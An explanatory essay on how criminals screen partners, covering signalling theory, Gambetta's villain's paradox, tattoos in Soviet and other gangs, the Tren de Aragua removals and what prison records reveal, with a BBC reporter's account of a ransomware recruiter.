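# How criminals identify and screen trustworthy partners, and what direct inspection would change for AI systems

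## Why is it hard for criminals to know whom to trust?

Criminals who work with others must choose partners without most of the help that lawful business relies on. They cannot check what a stranger claims about himself or take a cheat to court, and the stranger may be working for the police. Sociologists and economists study this as a problem of hidden information, in which each party knows things about himself that the other wants to know but cannot observe. Much of the research builds on *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, which draws its cases from prisons, mafias, terrorist groups and paedophile rings. AI systems that deal with one another may face a related problem, although one program can in principle examine another's code in a way that nobody can examine a stranger's intentions.

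Many offences need more than one person. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank cashier who wants to defraud the employer. The cashier needs help to reach customer details and approve payments, because banks often require two employees to sign off the same transaction. The paper cites a 2020 report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which collaborators carried out 51.4% of internal frauds, and a KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters, 62% of whom had colluded. Both figures cover only detected fraud, and schemes with more participants may be easier to detect, so the true shares could be lower.

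### A recruiter approaches a reporter

In July 2025 a stranger wrote to Joe Tidy, a cyber correspondent at the BBC, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The stranger, who went by Syn, claimed to recruit for Medusa, a gang whose affiliates break into organisations, steal or lock their data and demand a ransom. As Tidy recounts in *'You'll never need to work again'*, Syn offered him 15% of any ransom, and soon 25%, for access to BBC systems through his account. After consulting a senior editor, Tidy pretended to be interested.

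Both sides then tried to find out whom they were dealing with. Tidy told Syn that they could be "kids messing about or someone trying to entrap me", and asked for proof. Syn had already sent a link to a public warning about Medusa from the US authorities. Syn now added the address of the gang's dark web site and invited Tidy to contact the gang through its account on another secure messaging service. Anyone could have sent the links, so a reply from the gang's account would have been better evidence, provided that the account really belonged to the gang. Syn asked many questions about the BBC's network and wanted Tidy to run some code on his work laptop and report the result, which would have shown what access he had.

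After three days Tidy stalled, and Syn lost patience. Tidy's phone began receiving requests to approve a login to his BBC account, about one a minute. If he had accepted one, by mistake or to make them stop, the hackers would have had his access without his agreement and, presumably, without owing him anything. The BBC disconnected him from its systems as a precaution. Syn apologised, said the team had been testing the login page, and insisted the deal still stood. When Tidy did not answer for a few days, Syn deleted the account.

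### Four things a criminal cannot see

The stranger may be a state agent, meaning an undercover officer or informer who poses as a criminal. State agents are one kind of impostor. Impostors are people who claim a quality they lack, such as being a criminal, being loyal or being competent. Tidy did not work for the police, but he was an impostor because he pretended to be interested in the deal. This mistake did the recruiter fairly little harm, since a journalist only publishes a story. An undercover officer collects evidence for a trial and may learn the names of everyone else involved.

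A genuine criminal may still cheat. An insider could take an advance and hand over a useless password, or a gang could use a working password without paying for it. Tidy asked how he could know the gang would honour the agreement, and the login requests on his phone gave him some reason to think it would not.

Criminals have to judge a partner's competence as well as his loyalty, because a loyal partner who cannot do the work can still get everyone arrested. Syn apparently chose Tidy believing that Tidy had technical skills and high-level access to BBC systems. Tidy had no such access, and he is still not sure Syn knew that he was a correspondent who covers cyber security, not an employee who works in it.

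Finally, a partner who did his share of the work and took only his share of the money may still talk. The police may arrest him a year later for something else, and a prosecutor may offer him a lighter sentence for naming the others. Syn promised to delete the chat so that nobody would ever find Tidy, but deleting it would not erase what either party remembered.

A good enough test could show a criminal whether a potential partner is a police officer or can open a safe, because those facts are already settled when the two meet. But the partner himself may not know whether he will later cheat or talk to the police, because that depends partly on his character and partly on temptations that have not arisen yet.

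### The missing remedies

Lawful businesses also worry about dishonest and incompetent partners, but they have ordinary protections, the most important of which is probably the courts. Washington Monthly's *How violence is a source of trust* (2013) recalls that the economist Thomas Schelling counted the right to be sued among the most valuable rights in business. A supplier whom customers can sue can make promises they will believe, and so wins orders he would otherwise lose. Two drug dealers cannot give each other this assurance, because neither could take their contract to a judge without confessing to a crime.

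Criminals also cannot freely advertise their goods and services, as Gambetta points out, or rely on formal institutions to certify quality. Without advertising, a criminal meets few potential partners to compare. Approaching a new one is also risky, because the offer is evidence of an intended crime.

References fail for a similar reason. An honest applicant can give out colleagues' telephone numbers, but a crook who broadcasts his past jobs and present associates is likely to end up dead, as Katherine Mangu-Ward remarks in *Reading People's Faces*, her review of Gambetta's book for Reason. A gang also cannot hire a lawyer to defend its name or emblem against imitators, as a company does with a trademark. If another gang moves in, the remaining defence is violence.

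Criminals also lack open records of good work. A burglar can't safely point to past jobs the way a builder can point to finished houses, because proof that he entered a house is evidence of a crime. The slides *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?*, which classify 6,204 cases across five types of crime, describe the same difficulty with violence. A criminal can gain a reputation for violence only if people know he committed it, and that knowledge is incriminating.

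Threats can partly take the place of the courts. But where law enforcement is effective, violence often harms the group that uses it, according to an article in the magazine of the RCMP, Canada's federal police. It can attract attention, hinder the group's activities and make its members uncertain of one another, and above a certain level it can leave the group unable to function.

Some criminals can use the protection of the law. According to *How Is Illegal Activity Organized?*, intermediaries appear in 57% of cross-border cases and 26% of domestic ones, and 66% of the cases with an intermediary involve a formal commercial arrangement, such as a consultancy agreement or an agent's commission. Two parties who have never met can hire a broker under a contract that looks lawful. This presumably suits bribery and money laundering better than robbery.

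### The villain's paradox

Even if criminals could rule out police involvement, they would still have a problem that honest people don't, because a person willing to break the law with them is also likely to be willing to cheat them. Gambetta calls this the villain's paradox.

Andrighetto and colleagues divide the problem into selection and incentives. Selection means finding people who are prepared to cheat and avoiding the law-abiding, who will waste the recruiter's time at best and report him at worst. The incentive problem is that each collaborator would do better by keeping all the proceeds. Solving the first problem can make the second worse, because evidence that a candidate is willing to cheat is also a reason to fear that he will keep the money.

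*Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) contrasts criminals with law-abiding people, who can gain one another's trust by showing proof of their good deeds. Two criminals who learn of each other's misdeeds should, all else being equal, trust each other less.

The paradox describes a tendency, and there must be many exceptions, such as someone who robs banks but is honest with his friends. Some evidence for the tendency comes from a laboratory game that Andrighetto and colleagues built around the paradox, in which people who were dishonest when acting alone were also less trustworthy as partners in cheating.

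Gambetta's simplest answer is reputation. Criminals can build one by keeping their promises, and the prospect of future business then gives them a reason to behave well whatever their character. Andrighetto and colleagues suspect that such a reputation is an ambiguous signal, because a record of successful joint cheating is still a record of cheating. Gambetta also suggests that a criminal can show he has no lawful way of earning a living. A thief who could return to an accounting job next week can betray his partners and still support himself, while one who can do nothing else needs them to keep dealing with him. He should appear incompetent only at lawful work, because partners have no use for someone who is also incompetent at crime.

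### Signalling theory

The theory that Gambetta applies to criminals comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. Asking them does not help, because all of them would claim to be productive. Spence divided what the employer can observe into indices, such as age, which applicants cannot alter, and signals, such as education, which they can alter with time, effort or money.

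A signal, in the sense that matters here, is an act or display meant to convince others of a quality they cannot see. Suppose that being believed is worth b. The signal separates the genuine from impostors when

cost to the genuine < b < cost to the impostor.

People can rely on a signal if genuine partners gain by sending it and impostors would lose more than they could gain by faking it. LABSS's *Signalling theory*, a summary by an Italian research group, advises the audience to believe only actions that a would-be faker could not take. Sending a signal may require time and psychological strain as well as money, according to Spence.

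In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 and pays y for y units of education, while another group produces 2 and pays only y/2. Education does not raise anyone's output. The employer offers a wage of 2 to applicants with at least y* units of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else, so meeting the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers will not meet it if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if y*/2 is below 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer keeps using it because the applicants who meet it do turn out to be more productive. A threshold of 1.9 sorts the applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the productive workers 0.95 instead of 0.55. Nothing in the model pushes the threshold down to the lowest level that would separate the groups, and a gang may likewise go on demanding far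 more proof than it needs.

In the same model, the signal can also carry no information, because the genuine and the impostors look the same. Economists call this pooling. It happens when everybody sends the signal, or when nobody does because even those who have the quality would lose more than they gained by sending it. Suppose that half the workers belong to each group, and that the employer regards anyone with less education than some level y* as unproductive and everyone else as average. As long as y* is below 0.5, all the workers acquire the education and the employer learns nothing. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable entry requirement that serves no function. A gang's initiation ritual could presumably survive for the same reason.

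A suitable signal must also exist. Spence shows that if education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter unproductive workers from acquiring it, and three would cost productive workers more than they gained.

Trustworthy people can also find it too difficult to prove themselves outside the labour market. Gambetta has studied how taxi drivers decide which passengers are safe, and in an interview with Social Science Bites (2021) he described New York drivers, including Black drivers, who would not pick up young Black people. Passengers who meant no harm found this too difficult and complicated to prove, so they went without a taxi. A driver who never stops for such passengers never finds out that he was wrong about them. Spence identified the same problem in hiring, where an employer whose beliefs drive a group away receives no evidence that could correct those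 beliefs. A gang that admits only relatives has the same problem with strangers.

For criminals, the more dangerous failure occurs when a signal becomes less costly for impostors. Suppose being believed is worth 100, and a signal costs a genuine criminal 40 and an impostor 150, so only the genuine criminal gains by sending it. If the police pay 80 of an undercover officer's costs, his own cost drops to 70 and he gains by sending it too. The gang can respond by demanding a quarter more of the same signal. Genuine recruits then pay 50, while the officer's cost rises to 187.5, or 107.5 after the subsidy, which keeps him out again. But if the police cover whatever the gang demands, no level of the signal works. The police may also value admission more than any recruit does, because one officer inside can produce many convictions. A gang therefore has good reason to prefer signals whose cost no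 sponsor can cover.

A signal can also select for the wrong quality. Spence notes that one kind of ability may make a signal easier to send while another does not, so the signal is informative only for some jobs. An act of violence is presumably easier for a hardened criminal than for a police officer, but it may be easiest for a criminal with no scruples. A gang that demands violence from recruits could therefore keep out the police but favour the recruits most likely to cheat it, which is another case of the villain's paradox.

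Gambetta's book discusses costly signals and conventional signals separately. A conventional signal, such as a word or a badge, has its meaning by agreement and is easy to copy. The links that Syn sent to Tidy were conventional signals. A passage from the book in the blog post *Criminal ISO other criminals* gives dark glasses as an example. It quotes Joseph Pistone, the FBI agent who infiltrated two New York mafia families as Donnie Brasco, on how everybody on the street is suspicious until a newcomer proves himself. It also quotes a professional thief, who says that underworld language cannot show whether a person is trustworthy, because some outsiders learn it and some insiders are informers. These are separate problems, since even slang that no outsider could learn would not reveal an informer who grew up speaking it.

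Conventional signals remain useful between people who are already fairly sure of each other, and a group can make them more reliable by punishing people who use them without the right to. If the group catches one false user in five, and the punishment is equivalent to losing 600, a false user loses 120 on average, which is more than the 100 that being believed was worth in the example above. This protection depends on the group's ability to catch false users, and a sponsor who can shield them from punishment weakens it.

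### A worked example of screening

Screening means setting a test or condition that leads others to reveal their hidden qualities. Signalling concerns the same qualities, and the economists Kurlat and Scheuer note that the choice between the two words has traditionally depended on which party proposes the terms. A candidate who shows his scars unasked is signalling, while a gang that makes admission depend on a test is screening.

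Few tests perfectly separate genuine candidates from impostors. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 100 are impostors, and a test passes 90% of the genuine candidates and 20% of the impostors.

| Procedure | Genuine accepted | Impostors accepted | Impostors among those accepted | Genuine lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 900 | 100 | 10% | 0% |
| One test | 810 | 20 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Two independent tests | 729 | 4 | 0.5% | 19% |
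| Two tests, with the same impostors prepared for both | 729 | 20 | 2.7% | 19% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds that a candidate is an impostor start at 1 to 9. Each independent test the candidate passes multiplies those odds by 20/90, the ratio of the two pass rates, which gives 2 to 81 after one test and 4 to 729 after two.

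The last row shows what happens when the tests are not independent. If the 20 impostors who passed the first test are equally prepared for the second, it catches none of them. If it also rejects one genuine candidate in ten, the proportion of impostors among those who pass rises slightly. This is a realistic worry because the police prepare a false identity as a whole, so an officer who can answer some questions about his supposed past can probably answer more. A gang would do better with a second test that a different kind of impostor would fail.

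Whether a 2.4% risk of recruiting an impostor is low enough depends on the stakes. Recruiting without a test is worthwhile only if the loss from an impostor is less than 9 times the gain from a genuine partner. One test raises that limit to about 40 times the gain, and two independent tests raise it to about 182. Someone who risks a fine can recruit without a test, but someone who risks life imprisonment might refuse to work with anyone new even after two tests. The risk also depends on how common impostors are among the candidates. If they make up half, they are still 18% of those who pass one test.

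That starting proportion isn't fixed either. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013), a game-theoretic paper that draws on Gambetta's work on mimics and their dupes, models how mimicry and detection effort affect each other. If a gang checks everyone carefully, there is little point in sending impostors, so few come. Careful checking then seems wasteful, and the gang relaxes until impostors return. In the model's equilibrium, the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on how eager the mimics are. Moderately accurate detection may therefore keep mimicry rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide. Applied to crime, this would mean that when police become more eager to infiltrate gangs, the main effect is that gangs check harder.

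### Screening and hostages

Screening affects who gets in but doesn't change their motives. To economists, a hostage is anything of value that a person puts in a partner's power and loses if he breaks the agreement. Giving a hostage changes a person's incentives, so even someone of bad character has a reason to keep his word. The RCMP article describes criminals who use hostages to reassure a partner that they will not cheat, run off with the loot or report him afterwards.

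The hostage can be a piece of information, as in Schelling's story of a kidnap victim who confesses to a crime so that his captor can safely let him go. The same fact can be both screening evidence and a hostage. Suppose a candidate proves that he once committed a robbery. His partners learn that he is less likely to be a police officer and perhaps more likely to steal from them, but they can also report the robbery if he does. Gambetta and Przepiorka stress that this gives the partners leverage only if the authorities would probably punish the robbery once they heard of it, and are unlikely to discover it by themselves.

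Hostages mainly reduce the risk that a partner will cheat or talk. They cannot give him a skill he lacks, and they are a weak safeguard against a state agent whose employer will compensate him for the loss. A criminal has to rely on screening to detect incompetence and infiltration.

The value of the hostage also matters. Syn offered Tidy a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $55,000, as a hostage to show that the gang was not trying to swindle him. But Syn had also spoken of a ransom in the tens of millions, and Tidy's quarter of even $10 million would have been $2.5 million. If the gang had cheated him after a successful attack, it would have lost the deposit and kept the $2.5 million, so the deposit guaranteed Tidy at most $55,000.

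## What does a tattoo prove to other criminals?

A tattoo costs far less than the half a bitcoin that Syn offered Tidy as a deposit. *Cult of the 'Urka'* (Vincent, 2015), a thesis on criminals in the Soviet labour camps, describes prisoners who tattooed with three needles attached to a stick, and others who made dye from burnt boot soles, sugar and water. A man who has not earned a design can get it in an afternoon, for the same price as a man who has.

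A tattoo by itself is a conventional signal, like slang or dark glasses, unless something deters impostors from getting one. Possible deterrents are its permanence, the pain, the loss of lawful work, and punishment for wearing a mark one has not earned.

The pain of getting a tattoo is probably the weakest proof, because the needle hurts an impostor about as much as anyone else, so it mainly deters people who barely want to join. Permanence matters because it prolongs the tattoo's other disadvantages. An undercover officer who wears dark glasses can take them off when the operation ends, but he would still have a tattoo.

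People with good jobs lose the most earnings by getting a facial tattoo. Suppose again that being believed is worth 100, and that the pain of getting the tattoo counts as a loss of 20 for everyone. A man who has spent most of his adult life in prison loses another 10 in earnings, and a man with an ordinary career loses another 150. Their total losses are 30 and 170, so only the first man gains by getting the tattoo. But a career criminal who plans to rob the gang also loses only 30, so the tattoo doesn't protect the gang from him.

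### Soviet and Russian prisons

Imperial Russia branded convicts on the forehead with letters that stood for "thief" or "convict". Vincent writes that prisoners later took over the practice and tattooed their own foreheads, eyelids and cheeks. In the Soviet camps, tattoos reportedly came to indicate rank and record. Certain chest designs were reserved for gang leaders, and their lieutenants wore tattoos of military epaulettes. A church had one dome for each time the bearer had been in prison. Gambetta compares a criminal's tattoos and scars to lines on a professional résumé.

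A tattoo that claims a rank is only useful if someone can check the claim. The highest rank was the thief-in-law, or *vor v zakone*, a title that existing holders conferred at a ceremony called a coronation. Meduza's *From Stalin's camps to Putin's laws* (2019) points out that an impostor would have to name the thieves-in-law who took part in his coronation. They would be unlikely to back him up, and the criminal elite was small enough for others to ask them. A thief's tattoo therefore gave others a claim to check, and passing that check was much harder than copying the design.

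Prisoners who found through such an inquiry that a man had no right to his thief's tattoo could kill him, or make him remove it himself with a knife, sandpaper or broken glass.

Prisoners also tattooed one another by force. Someone who crossed a powerful gang leader could end up with the word "Informer" on his forehead, according to The Nation's *The Tattoo Archipelago*, and Vincent describes humiliating designs for men who lost at cards or broke the prisoners' code. These men lost their status and faced sexual violence. Nobody had a reason to fake such a mark, so it was probably more reliable evidence of how other prisoners had treated the bearer than a mark of high rank was, though an "Informer" tattoo did not prove that he had informed on anyone.

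It is uncertain how many tattoos carried a meaning. In a survey that the criminologist Mikhail Gernet published in 1924, student volunteers interviewed 198 adult prisoners and 37 juveniles in Moscow. Vincent reports that imitation accounted for about 41% of the recorded motives and boredom for 39%, while only 2% of the tattoos served as a sign. Prisoners may have hidden the meaning of secret signs from the students, and the survey took place long before the period in which the signs are supposed to have mattered most.

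That period was the Bitches' War, a violent conflict in the camps during and after the Second World War between thieves who refused any cooperation with the state and those who had served in the army or worked for the camp authorities. *Assessing sources* (Young 2017) discusses an account in which the tattoos' hidden meanings became a matter of life and death during this conflict and began to fade once the camps emptied after Stalin's death. Young calculates that, even on generous dates, the full system lasted about 15 years.

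Young also doubts the best-known record of the designs, by Danzig Baldaev, a prison warden who made more than 3,000 drawings. Only slightly more than half of the designs in the three published volumes have a reasonably reliable indication that a criminal wore them. Vincent relies on the same collection for many of the meanings given above, so the system of ranks may have been less orderly than it looks.

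The tattoos also lost value as more people copied them. Ordinary inmates saw that the thieves were in charge and copied their tattoos, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Criminals Display Their Prison Tattoos*. Tattooing later became fashionable in juvenile prisons, and criminal leaders stopped punishing unearned tattoos. This fits the model in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, where mimics return once their targets relax. Eventually anyone could buy a thief's design in a Moscow tattoo parlour.

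### The yakuza

Members of the yakuza, Japan's traditional organised crime groups, have long worn tattoos that cover the whole upper body. A shirt hides most of the tattoo, so a member can show it to other gangsters and still do ordinary business. This makes it weaker proof than a tattoo on the face that he has given up lawful life, although the many hours of tattooing suggest serious commitment.

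Some yakuza also lose all or part of a little finger, which they usually cut off themselves, traditionally to atone for an offence against a superior. Reason cites an estimate that 40% to 70% of yakuza had done so. By that estimate at least 30% had not, so an intact hand did not show that a man was an impostor. A missing finger is ambiguous too, because it suggests both that the man once failed his boss and that he accepted a painful penalty to stay.

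A missing finger is a better defence against state agents than a tattoo. A police force can pay for an officer's tattoo and perhaps for its removal, but it cannot give him back a finger, and few officers would lose one for an investigation, whatever the compensation. But people also lose fingers in accidents, so other yakuza would still need to know how the man lost his.

The yakuza also once used much weaker signals. Members carried business cards with the gang's emblem and their own rank, which any printer could have forged. The cards presumably worked because the gangs operated almost openly, so membership was easy to check, and because anyone who lied about it had reason to fear them. The yakuza were willing to defend their image by force. After the director Juzo Itami released a film in 1992 that portrayed them as bumbling idiots, three young men attacked him and slashed his face.

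### Does having no alternative make a partner dependable?

A facial tattoo is harder to hide than either of the Japanese marks. In *Branded*, Farrell (2009) quotes a description of a prisoner in Pollsmoor, South Africa, who had "Spit on my grave" tattooed across his forehead and an insult to his mother on his cheek. The gang system there, the Number, required a permanent mark as well as an oath.

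Gambetta argues that criminals choose tattoos that mark them as criminals because these ruin their chances of going straight. The bearer shows other criminals that "defection would be not so much unprofitable as impossible". In Reason, Katherine Mangu-Ward applies this argument to informers. A man with Aryan Brotherhood tattoos on his face, she writes, can hardly enter witness protection and become a kindergarten teacher in Ohio.

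Simple arithmetic shows when the argument works. Suppose a criminal earns v a year with his partners and could earn o a year elsewhere. If he cheats them he makes a single gain and loses the partnership. He does better to stay loyal when

gain from cheating < F × (v − o),

where F is the weight he gives to all future years together. If each year counts for 90% of the one before, F is 9. With v at 10 and o at 6, loyalty is worth 36, so he will cheat for a gain of 50. A facial tattoo that cuts his outside earnings to 1 raises the value of loyalty to 81, and he no longer cheats.

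Desperation weakens this effect. A man who needs money this week, or who expects to be in prison next year, gives less weight to the future. If each year counts for only 80% as much as the one before, F drops to 4 and loyalty is worth 36 even with the tattoo, so he takes the 50. The same happens if the police watch tattooed men more closely, because the partnership is then more likely to end in an arrest.

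The tattooed man's partners may also take advantage of him. Once he has nowhere else to go, they can cut his pay from 10 to 5 without losing him. For a patient man, that brings the value of loyalty back down from 81 to 36. Gambetta's argument therefore works only if the partners are also trustworthy, or at least have some reason to keep treating him decently.

What a tattoo proves also depends on which alternatives it removes. A tattoo that looks criminal but isn't tied to a particular gang closes off lawful jobs, but its wearer can still rob one gang and join another. A gang's emblem may also keep him out of rival gangs, which makes him more dependent on his own.

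A tattoo protects less against informing than the Ohio example implies. It makes it hard to start a new life under another name, so it reduces the value of witness protection. But a prosecutor can also offer a shorter sentence, which a man who expects to return to the same neighbourhood may value as much as anyone else would. If he has a long record, he probably faces a longer sentence, which gives the prosecutor more to bargain with. Mangu-Ward's inference that such a man is unlikely to inform is based on his situation, not on a count of who informed.

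Tattoos can stop proving that someone is a criminal if they become fashionable among law-abiding people. Mangu-Ward notes that as tattoos spread, even ink on the neck or wrists barely proves commitment to legal subcultures. One reader commented under Farrell's post that tattoos on the hands still meant prison, but later that day reported interviewing a job candidate who had a large tattoo on the back of the hand and almost certainly had no prison background.

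### When the police learn to read the marks

Tattoos that help gang members find one another can also help the police find them. The KGB approved of Baldaev's drawings because they helped it assess criminals' origins, according to The Nation. Another Soviet collector, Arkady Bronnikov, regularly helped solve cases by identifying culprits and corpses from photographs of their tattoos.

Prisoners tattooed harmless words whose letters stood for hostile messages. The Russian word for "elephant", for example, could stand for a threat to kill policemen. When the authorities worked out the most important meanings, prisoners began using acronyms for a wider range of sentiments. A group can change a code like this within a few months, but its older members still have the old tattoos.

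Economist Writing Every Day's *When Commitment Backfires* (2025) applies this problem to MS-13, a gang whose members wore highly visible tattoos as proof of loyalty. Such a tattoo is a commitment device, a way of limiting one's own future choices, and it can harm the wearer when circumstances change. In El Salvador, where MS-13 is one of the main gangs, the government declared a state of emergency in March 2022 and has since jailed tens of thousands of suspected gang members. The tattoos that had been useful inside the gang helped police identify its members, who could not easily remove them.

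The theory predicts that new recruits will avoid visible tattoos after such a crackdown, while older members remain identifiable. Testing this would require comparing members who joined before and after it. We cannot infer from the changed incentives alone how many gang members in El Salvador gave up tattoos, or whether earlier police campaigns had already persuaded them to.

In Russia the marks did become less visible, though for a partly different reason. A Washington Times (2018) review of the historian Mark Galeotti's work describes how criminals blended in with the new elite after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their tattoos disappeared or were hidden. They now had more to lose by looking like criminals. In the earlier example, if a genuine criminal's lost earnings rise from 10 to 90, the tattoo costs him 110 in total and he no longer gets it. His bare skin then looks the same as an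 impostor's, an outcome called pooling.

Prison policy also affects what a prisoner risks or loses by getting a tattoo. *Tattoo Prohibition Behind Bars* (D'Amico, 2008) reports that American prisons forbid inmates to give or receive tattoos, though most conduct manuals class tattooing as a minor violation. Staff also read tattoos as signs of gang membership, and removal programmes try to improve prisoners' chances of finding work. If removal became cheap and complete, a tattoo would no longer prove that its bearer had given up lawful work, and an undercover officer could wear one for the length of an operation.

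### The Tren de Aragua removals

In March 2025 the US government began to use tattoos as evidence for removing people from the country. President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) applied to Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. Officers were to decide whether each of them belonged to the gang by adding up points on a form with 20 items, including these:

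| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction for activity related to the gang | 10 |
| Admission of membership to an officer, even an unwitting one | 10 |
| Taking part in crime with other members | 6 |
| Law enforcement or intelligence report of membership | 4 |
| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia, drawings or dress known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Gang hand signs | 2 |
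| Social media posts showing gang symbols | 2 |
| Press report describing the person as a member | 2 |
| Group photograph with two or more known members | 2 |

Eight points were enough to validate someone as a member. With six or seven, the officer had to consult a supervisor and government lawyers. With five or fewer, the officer was not to validate the person for the time being, but according to the form, a low score did not rule out that the person was an alien enemy.

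The Independent reported that tattoos and dress, including high-end streetwear and clothes with Michael Jordan logos, could supply all eight points. As a safeguard, if all of a person's points came from symbols and associations, the form required the officer to consult a supervisor and the lawyers before deciding, even when the total was eight or more. But two points from another category removed that requirement. For example, a tattoo, a hand sign and a press report added up to eight points and needed only the supervisor's ordinary approval.

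The items also overlap. Suppose a man posts a photograph of himself with a crown tattoo and a Jordan shirt, and an officer takes both for gang symbols. The photograph could score four points for the tattoo, four for the clothes and two for the post. All ten points depend on one officer's beliefs about what members wear, so they are not independent evidence that the man is a member.

Those beliefs may have been wrong from the start. Law & Crime describes a motion in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cited experts on the gang who said it had never used tattoos or hand gestures to show membership. The ACLU represented the Venezuelans and chose which experts to cite. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt defended the government in general terms, telling reporters that officials used "a litany of criteria" (Aspen Public Radio, 2025), but this does not show that any particular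 criterion is informative.

If the experts are right, a tattoo hardly changes the odds that its wearer belongs to a gang. Suppose 10 of 1,000 migrants are members, and 20% of members and non-members alike have a crown tattoo. Then 2 members and 198 others have one, so 1% of the people with crowns are members, the same proportion as in the whole group. If members are twice as likely as others to have a crown, the proportion rises only to about 2%. But if a gang polices its mark so strictly that only one outsider in a thousand wears it, about 80% of the people with the mark are members, even if only 40% of members wear it.

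Officers who treat a popular design as a gang badge assume that such policing exists. A Soviet camp guard could make the same mistake. Young retells the story of the memoirist Mikhail Demin, who came from a prominent Bolshevik family. Guards at a prison in Kharkov placed him with the criminals because he had an ace of clubs tattooed on his shoulder. He had got the tattoo to remind himself never to gamble again, after losing even his clothes to a thief with marked cards.

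A few questions might have corrected the guards' mistake, and the same is true of the Venezuelan cases. The Department of Justice's guidance let a supervisor ask for an interview but gave the accused no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review. The lawsuit over the removals was largely about that problem. ACLU of DC's *J.G.G. v. Trump* records that a federal court temporarily protected the named plaintiffs on 15 March 2025, the day they sued. On 26 March an appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the order against the government, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Invocation of the Alien Enemies Act*.

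The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions on 7 April, in a ruling covered by the Congressional Research Service's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025). The Court held that detainees had to bring their challenges in the district where they were held, but were entitled to notice and a chance to contest their removal. It did not decide whether a tattoo is good evidence of membership. By then the government had flown many of the men to a prison in El Salvador, and El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange in July 2025.

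### Claims of membership on social media

A gang member who posts online reaches friends, rivals and the police at the same time. Posting a gang sign is easier than getting a tattoo, and the user can delete the post. Some TikTok users act out gang life inside modified versions of the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. Any credibility an online claim has must therefore come mostly from the people who respond to it.

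Leverso, Densley and Insco (2025), in *Keeping it real*, studied why members of Latino gangs in Chicago claim membership in public and how people come to see such claims as authentic. They collected 2,849 posts, and thousands of replies and comments, from a public Facebook page and analysed the exchanges as signals that unfold over time. The replies matter because they can come from people who know the poster or the gang. But a reply shows only whether its writer believed the poster, so a convincing impostor would leave the same record as a real member.

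The sociologist Forrest Stuart found that young men in gangs exaggerate their violence online and assume that their rivals do the same (Stanford News, 2019). They therefore search for and publish old photographs that contradict a rival's image. This exposure makes false claims riskier, much as questions about a coronation did for a false thief-in-law. It also punishes genuine members who have only exaggerated, so a damaging photograph may prove that a man is less violent than he pretends without proving that he is outside the gang.

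Researchers have also looked for signs that a post is a credible warning of violence. *Words matter when gangs cyberbang* (2026) reports that follower counts, share counts and particular hashtags correlate with gang-related aggression. A large following may make bluffing riskier, because more people can contradict the claim. But a hashtag is as easy to copy as a tattoo design, and gang members who learn that the police watch for it can stop using it.

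## What do prison terms and court files reveal about a partner?

Gambetta counts time served among the better credentials a criminal can offer a stranger, because it takes years to acquire. A Soviet prisoner's tattoo of three church domes stood for three prison terms, but he could get the tattoo in an afternoon without having served them.

A prison term is a good credential mainly because a state agent would be unlikely to serve one just to obtain it. To give an officer a real five-year record, a police force would have to lock him up for five years, starting long before it knew which gang it wanted him to join. Few officers would agree to this at any salary. An officer might accept a few weeks in a cell to get close to a suspect, so a short stay proves less than a long one.

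The police could also invent a record for an undercover officer. The state runs the courts and prisons, so it can easily produce false papers, but it cannot so easily produce former cellmates who remember the officer. Someone who claims to have spent four years in a particular prison risks meeting a person who was there at the time and never saw him. This check works best in a small prison system. The US federal system held 195,072 inmates in 2016, according to Department of Justice figures in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2016), so two men who both served long terms in it may never have met.

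Time served is much weaker evidence that someone is not an informer. Many informers are real criminals who began helping the police after an arrest, and they did serve the prison time they describe.

### What the length of a sentence leaves open

Careless criminals are also more likely to end up in prison. Suppose a city has 100 careful burglars and 100 careless ones, and the police catch 20 of the careful and 60 of the careless. Of the 80 who go to prison, 75% are careless, compared with half of the city's burglars. So while a prison record is evidence that a man is a real criminal, it is also some evidence that he is not a good one. Any single conviction may have been bad luck, such as a partner informing on him. One conviction in thirty years of burglary also suggests more skill than one conviction in a single year.

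A long sentence can be evidence of loyalty. If a man faced ten years and could have had five by naming his partners, he served five extra years by staying silent, which most disloyal people would not do. But others can conclude this only if they know that prosecutors made him an offer and that he had something to tell them, because a man who knew no names worth trading would also have served the full ten years.

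A short sentence is ambiguous too, because the man may have played a minor part, had a good lawyer, or cooperated with prosecutors. *Can Federal Sentencing Remain Transparent?* (Hornby, 2019), by a federal judge, describes how cooperation can lower a sentence in the American federal courts. If a defendant has given "substantial assistance" against someone else, prosecutors can ask the court for a lower sentence by filing a 5K1.1 motion, named after the relevant guideline. Such a motion can take the sentence below the statutory minimum. Prosecutors sought these reductions for 7,128 defendants in the 2017 fiscal year, or 10.8% of everyone sentenced.

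In the same year, however, 6,198 drug defendants qualified for the safety valve, a separate provision that also allows a sentence below the minimum. To qualify, defendants must meet certain criteria and truthfully tell prosecutors all they know about the offence and related ones, even if what they say is useless. A surprisingly short sentence for a drug offence therefore doesn't show whether a man helped convict anyone.

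### Why prisoners fight

Prisoners have a more immediate reason to assess a newcomer, because they cannot move away from him. They want to know whether he will defend himself and his belongings or give in to threats. Gambetta argues that many prison fights happen because prisoners lack this information. Fighting risks injury and punishment by the staff, so someone who would give in under pressure is unlikely to choose it. Even a prisoner who loses a fight can benefit, because others learn that robbing him will be painful.

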